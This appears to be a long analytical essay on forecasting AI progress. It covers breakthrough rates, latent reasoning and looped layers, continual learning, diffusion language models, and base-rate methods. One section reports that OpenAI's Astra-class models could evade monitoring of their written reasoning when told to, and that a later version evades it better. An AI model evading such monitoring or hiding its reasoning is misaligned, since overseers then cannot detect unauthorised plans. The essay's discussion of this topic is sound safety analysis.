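The horizon doubles g = g₀ + λs times a year, where g₀ is the part that comes from growth in computing and small improvements, λ is the number of breakthroughs a year, and s is the number of doublings each one adds. At 207 days per doubling, g is 1.76. If past breakthroughs came every three years on average and added one doubling each, they would account for 0.33 of the 1.76. A forecaster who extended the trend and then added these breakthroughs again would get 2.10 doublings a year, which is 19% too fast.

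Larger or more frequent breakthroughs would steepen the slope. The extra growth would be 0.67 doublings a year if breakthroughs still came every three years but added three doublings each, or if they stayed the same size but came every year.

Breakthroughs can make the forecast more uncertain even if they remain as large and as frequent as before. The line spreads their effect evenly over time, but they come at irregular intervals. If they occur at a constant average rate of one every three years, there is a 19% chance of none in five years and a 23% chance of three or more. If each adds one doubling, this irregularity alone moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by roughly nine months in either direction. A forecaster could include this uncertainty without changing the central date.

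The case for adding an allowance for breakthroughs also depends on which trend line a forecaster extends. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Like Kokotajlo, the author expects this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster who extends the recent line assumes that the speed-up from reasoning models will last, and has less reason to add an allowance than one who extends the line from 2019 to 2025.

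Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the objection that an allowance for very large breakthroughs double counts past progress. If most of the measured gain in pretraining came from the transformer, introduced in 2017, then no step since has been as large, and an allowance for the next one would overlap little with the recent trend. In one of their examples, a series of transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs but nothing compared with a simpler transformer. All of the apparent progress in that example comes from larger budgets and would stop if budgets stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such effects as weak evidence that forecasters cannot infer future algorithmic progress from the past.

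### Whether a new paradigm would break the trend

In May 2026, Scott Alexander predicted that a new paradigm would continue at the old rate. He also expected companies to adopt it faster than they adopted the transformer, because they have already built up their computing power. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a company willing to bet on it could quickly train a very large model. He estimated the waiting time for a new paradigm separately, using Lindy's law.

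Large existing budgets also make a jump more likely. When the transformer appeared, budgets were small, and its advantage grew as they did. If nobody had found it until 2023, switching from LSTMs would have been equivalent to an immediate 352-fold increase in training budget, based on figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Training budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so this would equal roughly four years of growth. A better-scaling method that arrives late could therefore lift capability well above the previous trend, unless that trend had already flattened.

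The arrival of reasoning models partly fits Alexander's account. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes reports in autumn 2024 that companies no longer saw enough return from scaling up pretraining. A new way to use computing power appeared at about the same time. But progress then sped up instead of continuing at the old rate. OpenAI had also released o1-preview before those reports spread, so it had invested in the new method before the stall was public knowledge, although it may already have seen weaker returns internally.

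Competition between designs can also keep progress smooth. A new kind of system often starts out worse than the established one, and people improve it until it is slightly better. Developers then switch, and performance doesn't jump even though the design has changed completely. If the new design also scales better, the trend gets steeper. In the online debate about continuity, one commenter gave even odds that a major new architecture would change only the slope. Another comment suggested an increase of 1.5 to 2 times in the rate of improvement.

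Byrnes expects a much sharper break. He thinks a paradigm after LLMs could reach AGI with very little compute and without depending on training data for its abilities. Researchers could then test changes far more quickly than with today's models. He also takes the history of LLMs to suggest that people soon get close to the best efficiency an approach allows, so a new approach might mature quickly too, though he does not consider this analogy strong evidence.

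Much of this disagreement is about how much computing the new method would need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training computing to exploit them. In that model, even a large improvement in algorithms has a limited effect until computing budgets grow. If Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, that limit would hardly apply.

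Alexander's prediction would rule out the kind of breakthrough Kokotajlo describes. Even the tenfold yearly growth of the reasoning era, a doubling every 110 days, is slower than the 73-day doubling Jurkovic's estimate would have required.

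## Latent reasoning, continual learning and diffusion models

A mild form of latent reasoning, one of the candidates Kokotajlo names, may already have reached a frontier model. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, runs its internal results through some of its layers more than once before it writes the next word. A more radical form would let a model reason at length without writing anything, but the published experiments with it use far smaller models.

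### Vectors instead of words

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, perhaps a hundred in a modern frontier model. The top layer produces a hidden state h, a list of numbers that holds the result of the calculation so far. A standard model uses h to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, picks one token x, and takes that token as its next input:

x ~ softmax(W · h), next input = e(x)

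Here W converts the hidden state into a score for each token, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and e looks up the chosen token's vector.

Later passes can also use stored results from earlier ones, but each layer can use only what the layer below it produced. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a written token, which carries little information. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so one token holds at most 16 bits. The hidden state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, or more than 12,000 bits at ordinary precision, though a model could not use all of them reliably.

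With latent reasoning, the model doesn't pick a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form:

next input = g(h)

The function g either leaves the hidden state unchanged or applies a learned conversion to it. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to generating text.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues called their version Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. They trained GPT-2 on problems with written solutions, then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. At each stage they trained the model only to predict the remaining text, so the vectors did not have to reproduce the missing words as long as they helped predict what came next.

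| Training method | School maths (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, but no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Vectors, but no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Coconut did much better than written reasoning on the logic puzzles, but the vectors explain little of the gain, since a model trained in the same stages without them scored almost as well. On the maths problems, the vectors added 12.5 points, but written reasoning still scored higher. Coconut used only about 8 tokens per maths problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning.

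The puzzles did show that latent reasoning can keep several options open, which written reasoning can't easily do. Each puzzle requires the model to find a path through a network of made-up facts. In one example, when Hao and colleagues made the model return to words after one latent step, it spread its probability over several next links, with 33% on the most likely one. After two latent steps, it put 87% on a link that followed from a different first choice. A model that reasons in words would already have committed to one option. Programmers also have to weigh several approaches before they know which will work, so this ability could help with writing software.

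### Why long latent reasoning is hard to train

Standard pretraining is fast because the text already exists. Each prediction needs only the real tokens before it, so the model can make all the predictions for a document at once. In Coconut, the input to each latent step is the output of the step before, so the steps have to run in order. Training with n latent steps takes n + 1 passes. That is manageable with six steps, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and replacing each token with a vector would require thousands of passes in a row.

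The problem remains under reinforcement learning. The model also generates text reasoning one token at a time, but the training update can then process all the tokens together. With latent steps, a full update has to trace errors back through the whole sequence in order.

Examples of reasoning in vectors are scarce too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* points out that transformers learn to reason in words partly by reading text in which people think aloud. The internet contains no such record in vectors. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a model trained to reason in vectors from the start did no better than one trained on answers alone.

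*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares Coconut with CODI, a method that trains a model to match, at certain steps, the hidden states of a version that reasons in words. Both methods therefore still depend on written reasoning as a starting point. The largest model compared had 4 billion parameters, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) counts models of up to 8 billion as large-scale in this research.

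In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Lunt (2025) expected models to still reason in written text at the end of 2027, because recurrent models (which feed their own results back in) are hard to train and expensive to run. He also doubted that passing on one vector would be enough, since a model's full intermediate state is much larger. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, companies adopt neuralese in March 2027.

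### Looping layers

A model can also do more of its reasoning in vectors by repeating layers before it produces each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of 3.5 billion parameters in three parts. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors e. Four middle layers, R, then update a state s over and over, starting from random numbers:

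s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1, 2, …, r

The last two layers turn the final state into a prediction. With 32 repeats, information passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct layers.

Because the looping happens separately for each token, training can still process a whole document at once, and it works on ordinary text without worked solutions. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of repeats at random during training so the finished model could use more of them on harder problems. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight repeats. The model's scores on reasoning tests rose as it looped more, up to a computing load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. They had enough computing power for only one large training run, on 800 billion tokens, and called the result a proof of concept.

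Looping also takes up no space in the context window, whereas written reasoning and Coconut's vectors take up more as the reasoning gets longer (*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, 2026).

Each repeat can start only after the previous one finishes, so doubling the number of repeats roughly doubles both the delay and the memory needed for stored results. *LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this overhead by giving each token, in the second pass, the first-pass result of the token before it instead of its own. The computer can then run the passes in parallel.

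Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model, with one to four passes, on the same 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, the one-pass model solved 43.0% of the problems, the two-pass model 64.4% and the three-pass model only 27.6%. They attribute the fall to the shortcut of using a neighbour's result, which does about the same damage on every pass, while the benefit of another pass shrinks quickly after the second. Slower, sequential looping avoids this damage and might allow more passes.

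The 21-point jump is large, but it doesn't show that looping is the best use of computing power. The two-pass model did about twice as much calculation per token, and a larger ordinary model using as much calculation might have improved as well. Extra calculation can't be the whole explanation, though, since the three-pass model used even more and did worse.

Results from small recurrent models also need checking against simpler designs. In 2025 the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with only 27 million parameters, did strikingly well on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then replaced the model's hierarchical design with an ordinary transformer and got about the same result.

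### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The report in The Information relied on an anonymous source, who said that Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looped layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same day. He did not deny the looping, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

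Depth here means the number of layers that information can pass through before the model has to write a token. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer model goes through its second and third layers three times, so information passes through eight layers, as in an ordinary eight-layer model. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, but if it was 120 layers, Astra's would be at most 240. Astra would still have to write out most of a long argument.

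The reports alarmed safety researchers because developers monitor written reasoning to catch models that are planning something unauthorised. Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki and several colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that a larger ordinary model also does more of its calculation without writing it out. Written reasoning was never a full record of how a model reaches its answer. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that a model's hidden states often show whether its answer will be correct before it has written out the relevant steps.

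Depth may be a poor measure of how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. A forum contributor independently tested OpenAI's models with written reasoning switched off, measuring how long a problem each could solve half the time. Astra's result was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, and seven times GPT-4's. The looping might explain Astra's lead, but so might better training or a larger model.

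OpenAI found in tests that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning when testers told them to, mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

How much capability looping adds matters more for a timeline forecast. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that the change seems to make OpenAI's models more capable, but gives no figure. Astral Codex Ten argues that a repeated layer helps less than a new one because it adds no room for knowledge. An AI model asked for estimates for that post put the gain from doubling depth by looping at 0.03 of a generation, and the gain from doubling the number of real layers at 0.25, where one generation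 is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An AI model's guess is weak evidence, and Yang and colleagues' result suggests that looping can matter much more, at least in a small programming model.

If the gain from Astra's looping is small, the trend forecast already covers it, because developers have been adding depth for years and looping is one more way to do so. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the looping as a step towards more hidden reasoning and says the important question is how large a step it is. A model that could loop for thousands of layers without writing any text would be much closer to what Kokotajlo meant by neuralese.

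The answer for the mild form also depends on when Kokotajlo's window of one to two years opened. For looping to count, superhuman coders would have to arrive by February 2027 if the window opened with Geiping and colleagues' paper in February 2025, or by September 2028 if it opened with Astra.

OpenAI's decision to limit looping also affects any rate of adoption. A developer may limit its use of a method that works so that it can still read its model's reasoning. Competition could lead developers to use such methods more if a rival gained a clear lead with hidden reasoning.

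### Continual learning

An LLM normally starts every session with the same weights, even if it worked on the same project the day before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is why companies struggle to use LLMs as they would use employees. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his own work. When he rewrote an LLM's paragraphs and explained what was wrong, its suggestions improved, but by the end of the session it had lost that understanding.

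Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel saw no obvious way to build continual learning into current LLMs. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

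The three main ways to give a model lasting memory are to update its weights, let it save notes outside the model, and give it a context window long enough to hold its whole working history.

#### Updating the weights

Training on new material changes weights that the model also uses for older skills. If L_new measures its errors on the new material and L_old its errors on the old, a small training step changes the old errors by about

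ΔL_old ≈ −η · (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

Here η is the step size, and each gradient ∇L is the direction of weight change that increases those errors fastest. Learning the new task also reduces errors on the old one when the two gradients point in similar directions, but increases them when the gradients point in opposite directions. *Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when many steps that increase the old errors erase the model's earlier abilities.

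Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data, but this adds to the cost of every update. They can also freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, which limits how much the model can learn. Separate weights for every customer would make the model more expensive to run, because a company could no longer serve all its users with one shared copy.

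In 2025, researchers at MIT tested a self-editing method called SEAL. After reading a passage, a model writes its own study notes and trains on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the notes that help it answer questions without the passage. Accuracy on these questions rose to 47.0%, from 33.5% for a model trained on the passage alone. However, the forgetting problem remained, and the model did worse on earlier passages as it made more edits.

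Nested Learning, which Google researchers published later that year, addresses forgetting by updating parts of a model at different speeds. Fast parts adjust to the current input, while slow parts preserve older knowledge. The published experiments used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about forgetting in a frontier model that learns from months of work.

Greenblatt disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is too unlike human learning to serve the same purpose. He thought people improve at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. An AI could do the same, but current systems judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt. He saw these as differences of degree, and both weaknesses are shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning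 would probably be enough, though no company offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

#### Notes and long context

A model can keep notes without any change to its weights. Patel objects that summaries leave out too much. The programming tool Claude Code condensed long sessions into a summary and then often undid an improvement he had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected notes to work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text, than in other jobs. If he is right, this weakness matters less for superhuman coders than for AI employees in general.

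A long enough context window would remove the need to summarise. In an online discussion of METR's trend, one commenter estimated that a person reads or thinks about 40,000 tokens a day, or 1.2 million in a month and 44 million in three years. Companies then offered windows of about a million tokens. The memory of the computers that run these models was growing fast, from at most 1.4 terabytes in an eight-chip server to 14 terabytes in a newer, larger system. The commenter expected 147 terabytes by 2028, and saw no particular reason why long context would need a new invention rather than more scale and some training in how to use it.

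Even if long context lets a model look up everything it has read, the model might not become more skilled. Long context also gives no simple way to combine what many copies of a model have learned. Patel considers this pooling one of the greatest advantages of continual learning, because a single AI could learn from every job its copies do.

#### Whether superhuman coders need it

Greenblatt doubted that a lack of learning on the job was the main obstacle for AI in software engineering. In 2025, AI systems could not match engineers who had three hours for a task, and he thought they usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently. He expected companies to automate AI research fully before AI learned as efficiently as the best people.

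One *AI 2027* author gave a 50% chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's forecast. The forecast assumes that superhuman coders will arrive first and speed up the research. Until then, developers could retrain their models on real work every week, and eventually every day. In this account, continual learning comes after superhuman coders, so it could not be the breakthrough that leads to them.

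A sudden advance could still have very large effects. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10²³ operations of computation, and he expected AI companies to soon use 10²⁷ for a training run. If a model learned as much from each operation as a person does, that run would give it the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. A method that efficient would easily meet Kokotajlo's condition, but weekly retraining or a longer context window might not raise progress above the existing trend.

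### Diffusion language models

A standard language model learns to predict the next token. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. During training, the developer picks a random fraction t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with that probability. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, and training minimises

L = −E[(1/t) · Σ log p(hidden token | visible text)]

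where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and E is the average over texts and values of t. The factor 1/t stops heavily masked texts from dominating the total.

To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions it gives the highest probability, blanks out the rest and predicts those again. If it fills in 256 tokens over 64 passes, it keeps an average of four tokens per pass, while a standard model would need 256 passes.

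Tokens filled in together can clash because the model picks each one independently. Suppose a sentence could equally well end in "New York" or "Los Angeles". If the model picks each word separately, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". More passes reduce such mistakes but make the model slower. The same trade-off affects coding, because many details in a program have to agree, such as the name of a variable on two different lines.

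LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, showed in early 2025 that diffusion could produce a capable general language model. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, after training on 2.3 trillion tokens compared with Llama 3's 15 trillion. The first LLaDA was not fast, because it recalculated the whole answer on every pass, while a standard model can store its results for text it has already written.

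Inception Labs designed its Mercury models for speed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the smaller Mercury Coder model at 1,109 tokens per second and the larger one at 737, each on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Inception said the models were up to ten times as fast as other models built for speed, with comparable quality.

Google reported that Gemini Diffusion generates 1,479 tokens per second, excluding a start-up delay of just under a second. It compared the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its small standard models. Gemini Diffusion scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems (30.9% against 28.5%), but lower on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs (22.9% against 28.5%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (40.4% against 56.5%).

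Ant Group's LLaDA2.0, from late 2025, has 100 billion parameters. Its developers converted an existing standard model to diffusion instead of training one from scratch. If conversion works at larger sizes, a company could try diffusion on a frontier model without paying for a second pretraining run.

#### Whether speed is enough

Faster text generation would help a model reach the speed required of a superhuman coder, but it would not by itself enable the model to do harder tasks. The speedup is also limited because coding agents spend time running programs and waiting for tests. If an agent spends half its time generating text, making generation ten times as fast would make the whole task only 1.8 times as fast, and instant generation would only double the speed.

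A company could use the extra speed to make more attempts at each problem, though it would still need a test to pick out a correct one. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 40%. If it succeeds only once in a thousand tries, ten attempts raise the chance to only about 1%. Repeated attempts therefore help little with tasks far beyond the model's ability.

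Diffusion offers the largest speed gain when a chip serves one user, because a standard model then leaves much of the chip idle and diffusion uses that spare capacity. The gain is smaller when many users share the chip. A company would need to run many copies of a superhuman coder at once, so the total cost per task matters as well as the speed of each copy.

Diffusion does little to make pretraining more efficient, because standard models already process their training text in parallel. It could help more with reinforcement learning, where models must generate large numbers of attempts to learn from. That would shorten experiments and might speed up progress, but the speed and quality figures for LLaDA, Mercury and Gemini Diffusion don't show this happening. On that evidence, faster generation alone would not meet Kokotajlo's condition.

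### Which candidates still need a discovery

An annual probability suits a breakthrough that could come in any year. Long latent reasoning is one example, because developers cannot yet train a model to keep looping until it has solved a problem. Another is a way of updating weights that learns as efficiently as people do without erasing old skills. The two breakthroughs may not be independent, since Greenblatt thought better continual learning might come from something like neuralese, a form of latent reasoning.

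If long context is enough for continual learning, achieving it may require no new discovery. Its arrival would depend on memory, cost and further training. A forecaster can extrapolate all three, so continual learning would belong in the trend forecast.

Outsiders may not know which searches have already succeeded. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI first became confident in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1-preview, that it could scale up the training of reasoning models.

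Bounded looping and diffusion are already known methods, but it is uncertain whether they can lift a frontier model well above the trend. Large trials may settle that within a few years. Suppose a forecaster gives diffusion a 20% chance of succeeding, expects the answer within four years, and considers success equally likely in each year. The chance of success is then 5% in the first year, the same as with a constant annual rate of 5%. Over four years it is 20%, compared with 19% at the constant rate. Over ten years, the constant rate gives a 40% chance of a breakthrough, but the forecaster's estimate for diffusion is still 20%, because the trials would have ended six years earlier.

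## Estimating the rate from past breakthroughs

Scott Alexander's list of landmarks "on the road to modern LLMs", published on Astral Codex Ten, has six entries:

- neural networks, in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of artificial neurons, in 1967
- modern deep learning, in 2010
- the transformer and the LLM, in 2017
- training from human feedback and the chatbots it produced, in 2022
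- step-by-step written reasoning, in 2024

Alexander's list has six landmarks in the 76 years from 1950 to 2026, a rate of 7.9% a year, which is almost exactly what Kokotajlo suggested. But Alexander drew up the list to ask how new a method AGI would need, and the match doesn't show how Kokotajlo reached his figure. Kokotajlo's rate is also for a breakthrough that brings superhuman coders within two years, a much stricter criterion that none of the six landmarks met.

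### Counting the landmarks

Dividing the number of landmarks by the number of years gives a usable rate if landmarks occur independently and the rate stays constant. The count then follows a Poisson distribution, which shows how much it could vary by chance. A true average of anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1 landmarks in 76 years could plausibly have produced six, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 3% to 17% a year.

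| Period | Landmarks | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 2026 | 6 | 7.9% | 3% to 17% |
| 1950 to 2026, without the first landmark | 5 | 6.6% | 2% to 15% |
| 2010 to 2026 | 4 | 25% | 7% to 64% |
| 2010 to 2026, without the first landmark | 3 | 19% | 4% to 55% |

These are continuous rates. The matching yearly probabilities are slightly lower, for example 7.6% instead of 7.9% and 22% instead of 25%.

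Leaving out the first landmark corrects a bias. Someone who starts counting in 2010 because deep learning took off that year is certain to find at least one landmark, even if the true rate is tiny. Counting that landmark adds 1/n on average to a rate estimated over n years, which is about 6 percentage points for 16 years but only 1.3 for 76.

The rate also doesn't look constant. If it were, there would be only about a 2% chance that four or more of the six landmarks would fall in the last 16 years. That figure is a little too low, because the cluster itself suggested 2010 as a starting point. Growth in research may have raised the rate, but people may also remember recent advances better. Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation, which nearly all neural networks use to learn, became widely known in 1986, and the LSTM dates from 1997. Adding both raises the long-run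 rate from 7.9% to 10.5%. Dropping human feedback from the original list instead, because it did not clearly change capability trends, lowers the rate to 6.6%.

Short lists of landmark breakthroughs tend to have about six entries, whatever period they cover. A rate calculated by dividing the number of entries by the number of years therefore partly reflects how much detail the author wanted.

Hindsight also affects which methods get onto the list. Alexander started from LLMs and worked backwards, so he found only steps that led to them. A similar list made in 1985 might have included expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, which have little to do with today's LLMs. People at the time could not easily tell which methods would matter later. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten left an AI PhD programme in 2016, six years after Alexander's date for the arrival of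 deep learning, believing deep learning was a fad.

### The wait since the last landmark

Alexander himself estimated the wait with Lindy's law, which needs only the date of the last comparable advance. One way to derive his numbers is to suppose that today is a random point in the gap between two such advances. Let a be the number of years since the last one and w the number of years until the next. The fraction of the gap that has already passed, a/(a + w), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if this fraction is at least a/(a + t), so the chance is

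P(t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine (9/18). For an advance as important as deep learning, a is 16, so the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen.

Alexander aims this argument at people who think AGI is far off because LLMs cannot lead to it. His examples are Yann LeCun, who thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, and Gary Marcus, who expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander argues that even if they are right, there is a one in four chance that the missing paradigm will appear within three to five years.

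Lindy's law implies that the rate falls over time. If k more years pass without a comparable advance, the chance of one in the following year is 1/(a + k + 1).

| Further years without an advance | Next-year chance, counting from the transformer | Next-year chance, counting from deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Over the first decade, Alexander's estimate of the chance that a successor to the transformer has appeared hardly differs from the result of assuming a constant 8% chance each year. After nine years, his estimate is 50% and the constant rate gives 53%. After thirty years, his estimate is 77% and the constant rate gives 92%.

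"Nine years ago, so nine more years" can also refer to either a median or an average wait. Alexander uses the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, instead defines the law as average remaining lifetime being proportional to present age. If the average remaining wait equals the time already waited, a, the chance that nothing happens within t years is (a/(a + t))². With a at nine years, the chance of an advance within three years is then 44% instead of 25%, and the median wait is 3.7 years. In Alexander's version, the average wait is infinite because very long waits remain fairly likely.

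The estimate also depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable. If the reasoning methods of 2024 count, a is only two years, and the chance of another such advance in the next year is one in three. Forecasters may not yet know which recent advances are comparable, just as few people in 2018 could have known how important the transformer would become. If a method from 2025 turns out to matter as much, nine years is the wrong value for a.

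Alexander's own list allows a small test of Lindy's law against a constant rate. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, Lindy's law implied an even chance of another landmark by 1985. The next one on his list came in 2010. From 1976, the chance of a wait at least that long was 21% under Lindy's law and 7% under a constant rate of 7.9% a year. This is only weak evidence for Lindy's law, because it rests on a single gap that would have ended in 1986 if the list had included backpropagation.

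Alexander considers whether the next paradigm might be harder to find because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. He thinks the growing number of researchers more than makes up for this, so he treats the Lindy estimate as an upper limit on the wait.

### Greenblatt's estimate of one per decade

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI seem to come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for the automation of software engineering. People online credit him with a broader estimate of about one major conceptual breakthrough per decade, which would include advances that don't break a trend.

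One breakthrough per decade corresponds to a yearly probability of 9.5%, and one every two years to 39%. Greenblatt's comparison counts against the higher figure, but his wording is consistent with either 5% or 15% a year.

This event is closer to Kokotajlo's than the landmarks on Alexander's list are, but the evidence for its rate is thin. Greenblatt lists no cases, so readers can't count them again under another definition or check whether he chose them with hindsight. Software engineering by AI is also too recent to have its own record. Greenblatt names Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a year and a half before he wrote, as the first AI that could do a little software engineering as an agent. A rate of one per decade must therefore come from AI more broadly, or from a general impression.

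In the same post, Greenblatt put the probability of "powerful AI", Anthropic's term for systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, at about 6% by early 2027. He thought this would probably require an algorithmic breakthrough. A rate of one breakthrough per decade implies a 14% chance of at least one in the eighteen months his forecast covered. If the whole 6% came from breakthroughs, more than two in five of them would have to lead to powerful AI before the period ended. That figure seems high, since a breakthrough could come late in the period. Greenblatt says he moved his estimate towards those of people with very short timelines, which may partly explain it.

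He also expects the rate to fall as the field grows. When many researchers contribute, their improvements average out, so any single one stands out less. But the value of research results may vary so much that a few still dominate, which would weaken the averaging. His expectation could be consistent with Alexander's view that more researchers shorten the wait, because discoveries could become more frequent while fewer of them are large enough to break the trend.

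### Davidson's rate for something that has never happened

A forecaster can count past landmarks in AI, but AGI hasn't been built yet. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Davidson imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and each year hears only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has yet built AGI.

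He treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The traditional tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible chance as equally likely at the start. After n failures, the rule gives a probability of success of 1/(n + 2) for the next trial.

Laplace's rule is far too optimistic for AGI. With one-year trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials.

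Davidson replaces the initial 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, f, which he bases on how hard similar goals have been. In his usual version, the probability for the next year after n failures is

p = 1/(1/f + n)

His central value is f = 1/300, which corresponds to an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years. With 64 failed years from 1956 to the end of 2020, the probability for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 0.27%. To get the probability by the end of 2036, he multiplies the chances of failure in each of the next 16 years. Most of the terms cancel:

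P = 1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

This has the same form as Lindy's law, t/(a + t), but a is now 363 years, the sum of 64 years of actual research and 299 years that represent the expected difficulty of the goal.

Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 is higher, at about 8%. He combined the calendar-year version with others that measure trials by research effort or computing power, and gave 10% initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

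#### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson considered four reference classes, and he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten attempts, with fewer than 0.5 successes expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
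| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long mathematicians took to resolve them | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but it is also the most prone to hindsight bias because all 11 examples are successes. If every such project eventually succeeded, a median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76. He reduced this to a cautious 1/300, partly to allow for failures missing from the examples. Nobody has counted those failures, so the size of the reduction is a judgement. The third class has only two cases, and Davidson says that possibly no past technology had an impact comparable to AGI's.

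The second class largely avoids hindsight, because scientists were already pursuing these technologies in 2020, before anyone knew which would succeed, but it has no results yet. Davidson supplied the expected number of successes himself, to check that his method would not predict an absurd number of transformative inventions.

In a discussion of Epoch AI's summary of the method, one reader also questioned the starting point, arguing that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argues that the framework does not need literal trials. He sees it as a way to spread probability reasonably over the total years, research effort or computing power that AGI might take, and argues that the inputs affect the result far more than the trial model does.

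#### What has happened since 2021

If no system built so far counts as AGI, the formula's forecast falls each year. Counting 2021 through 2025 as five more failures would reduce the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%.

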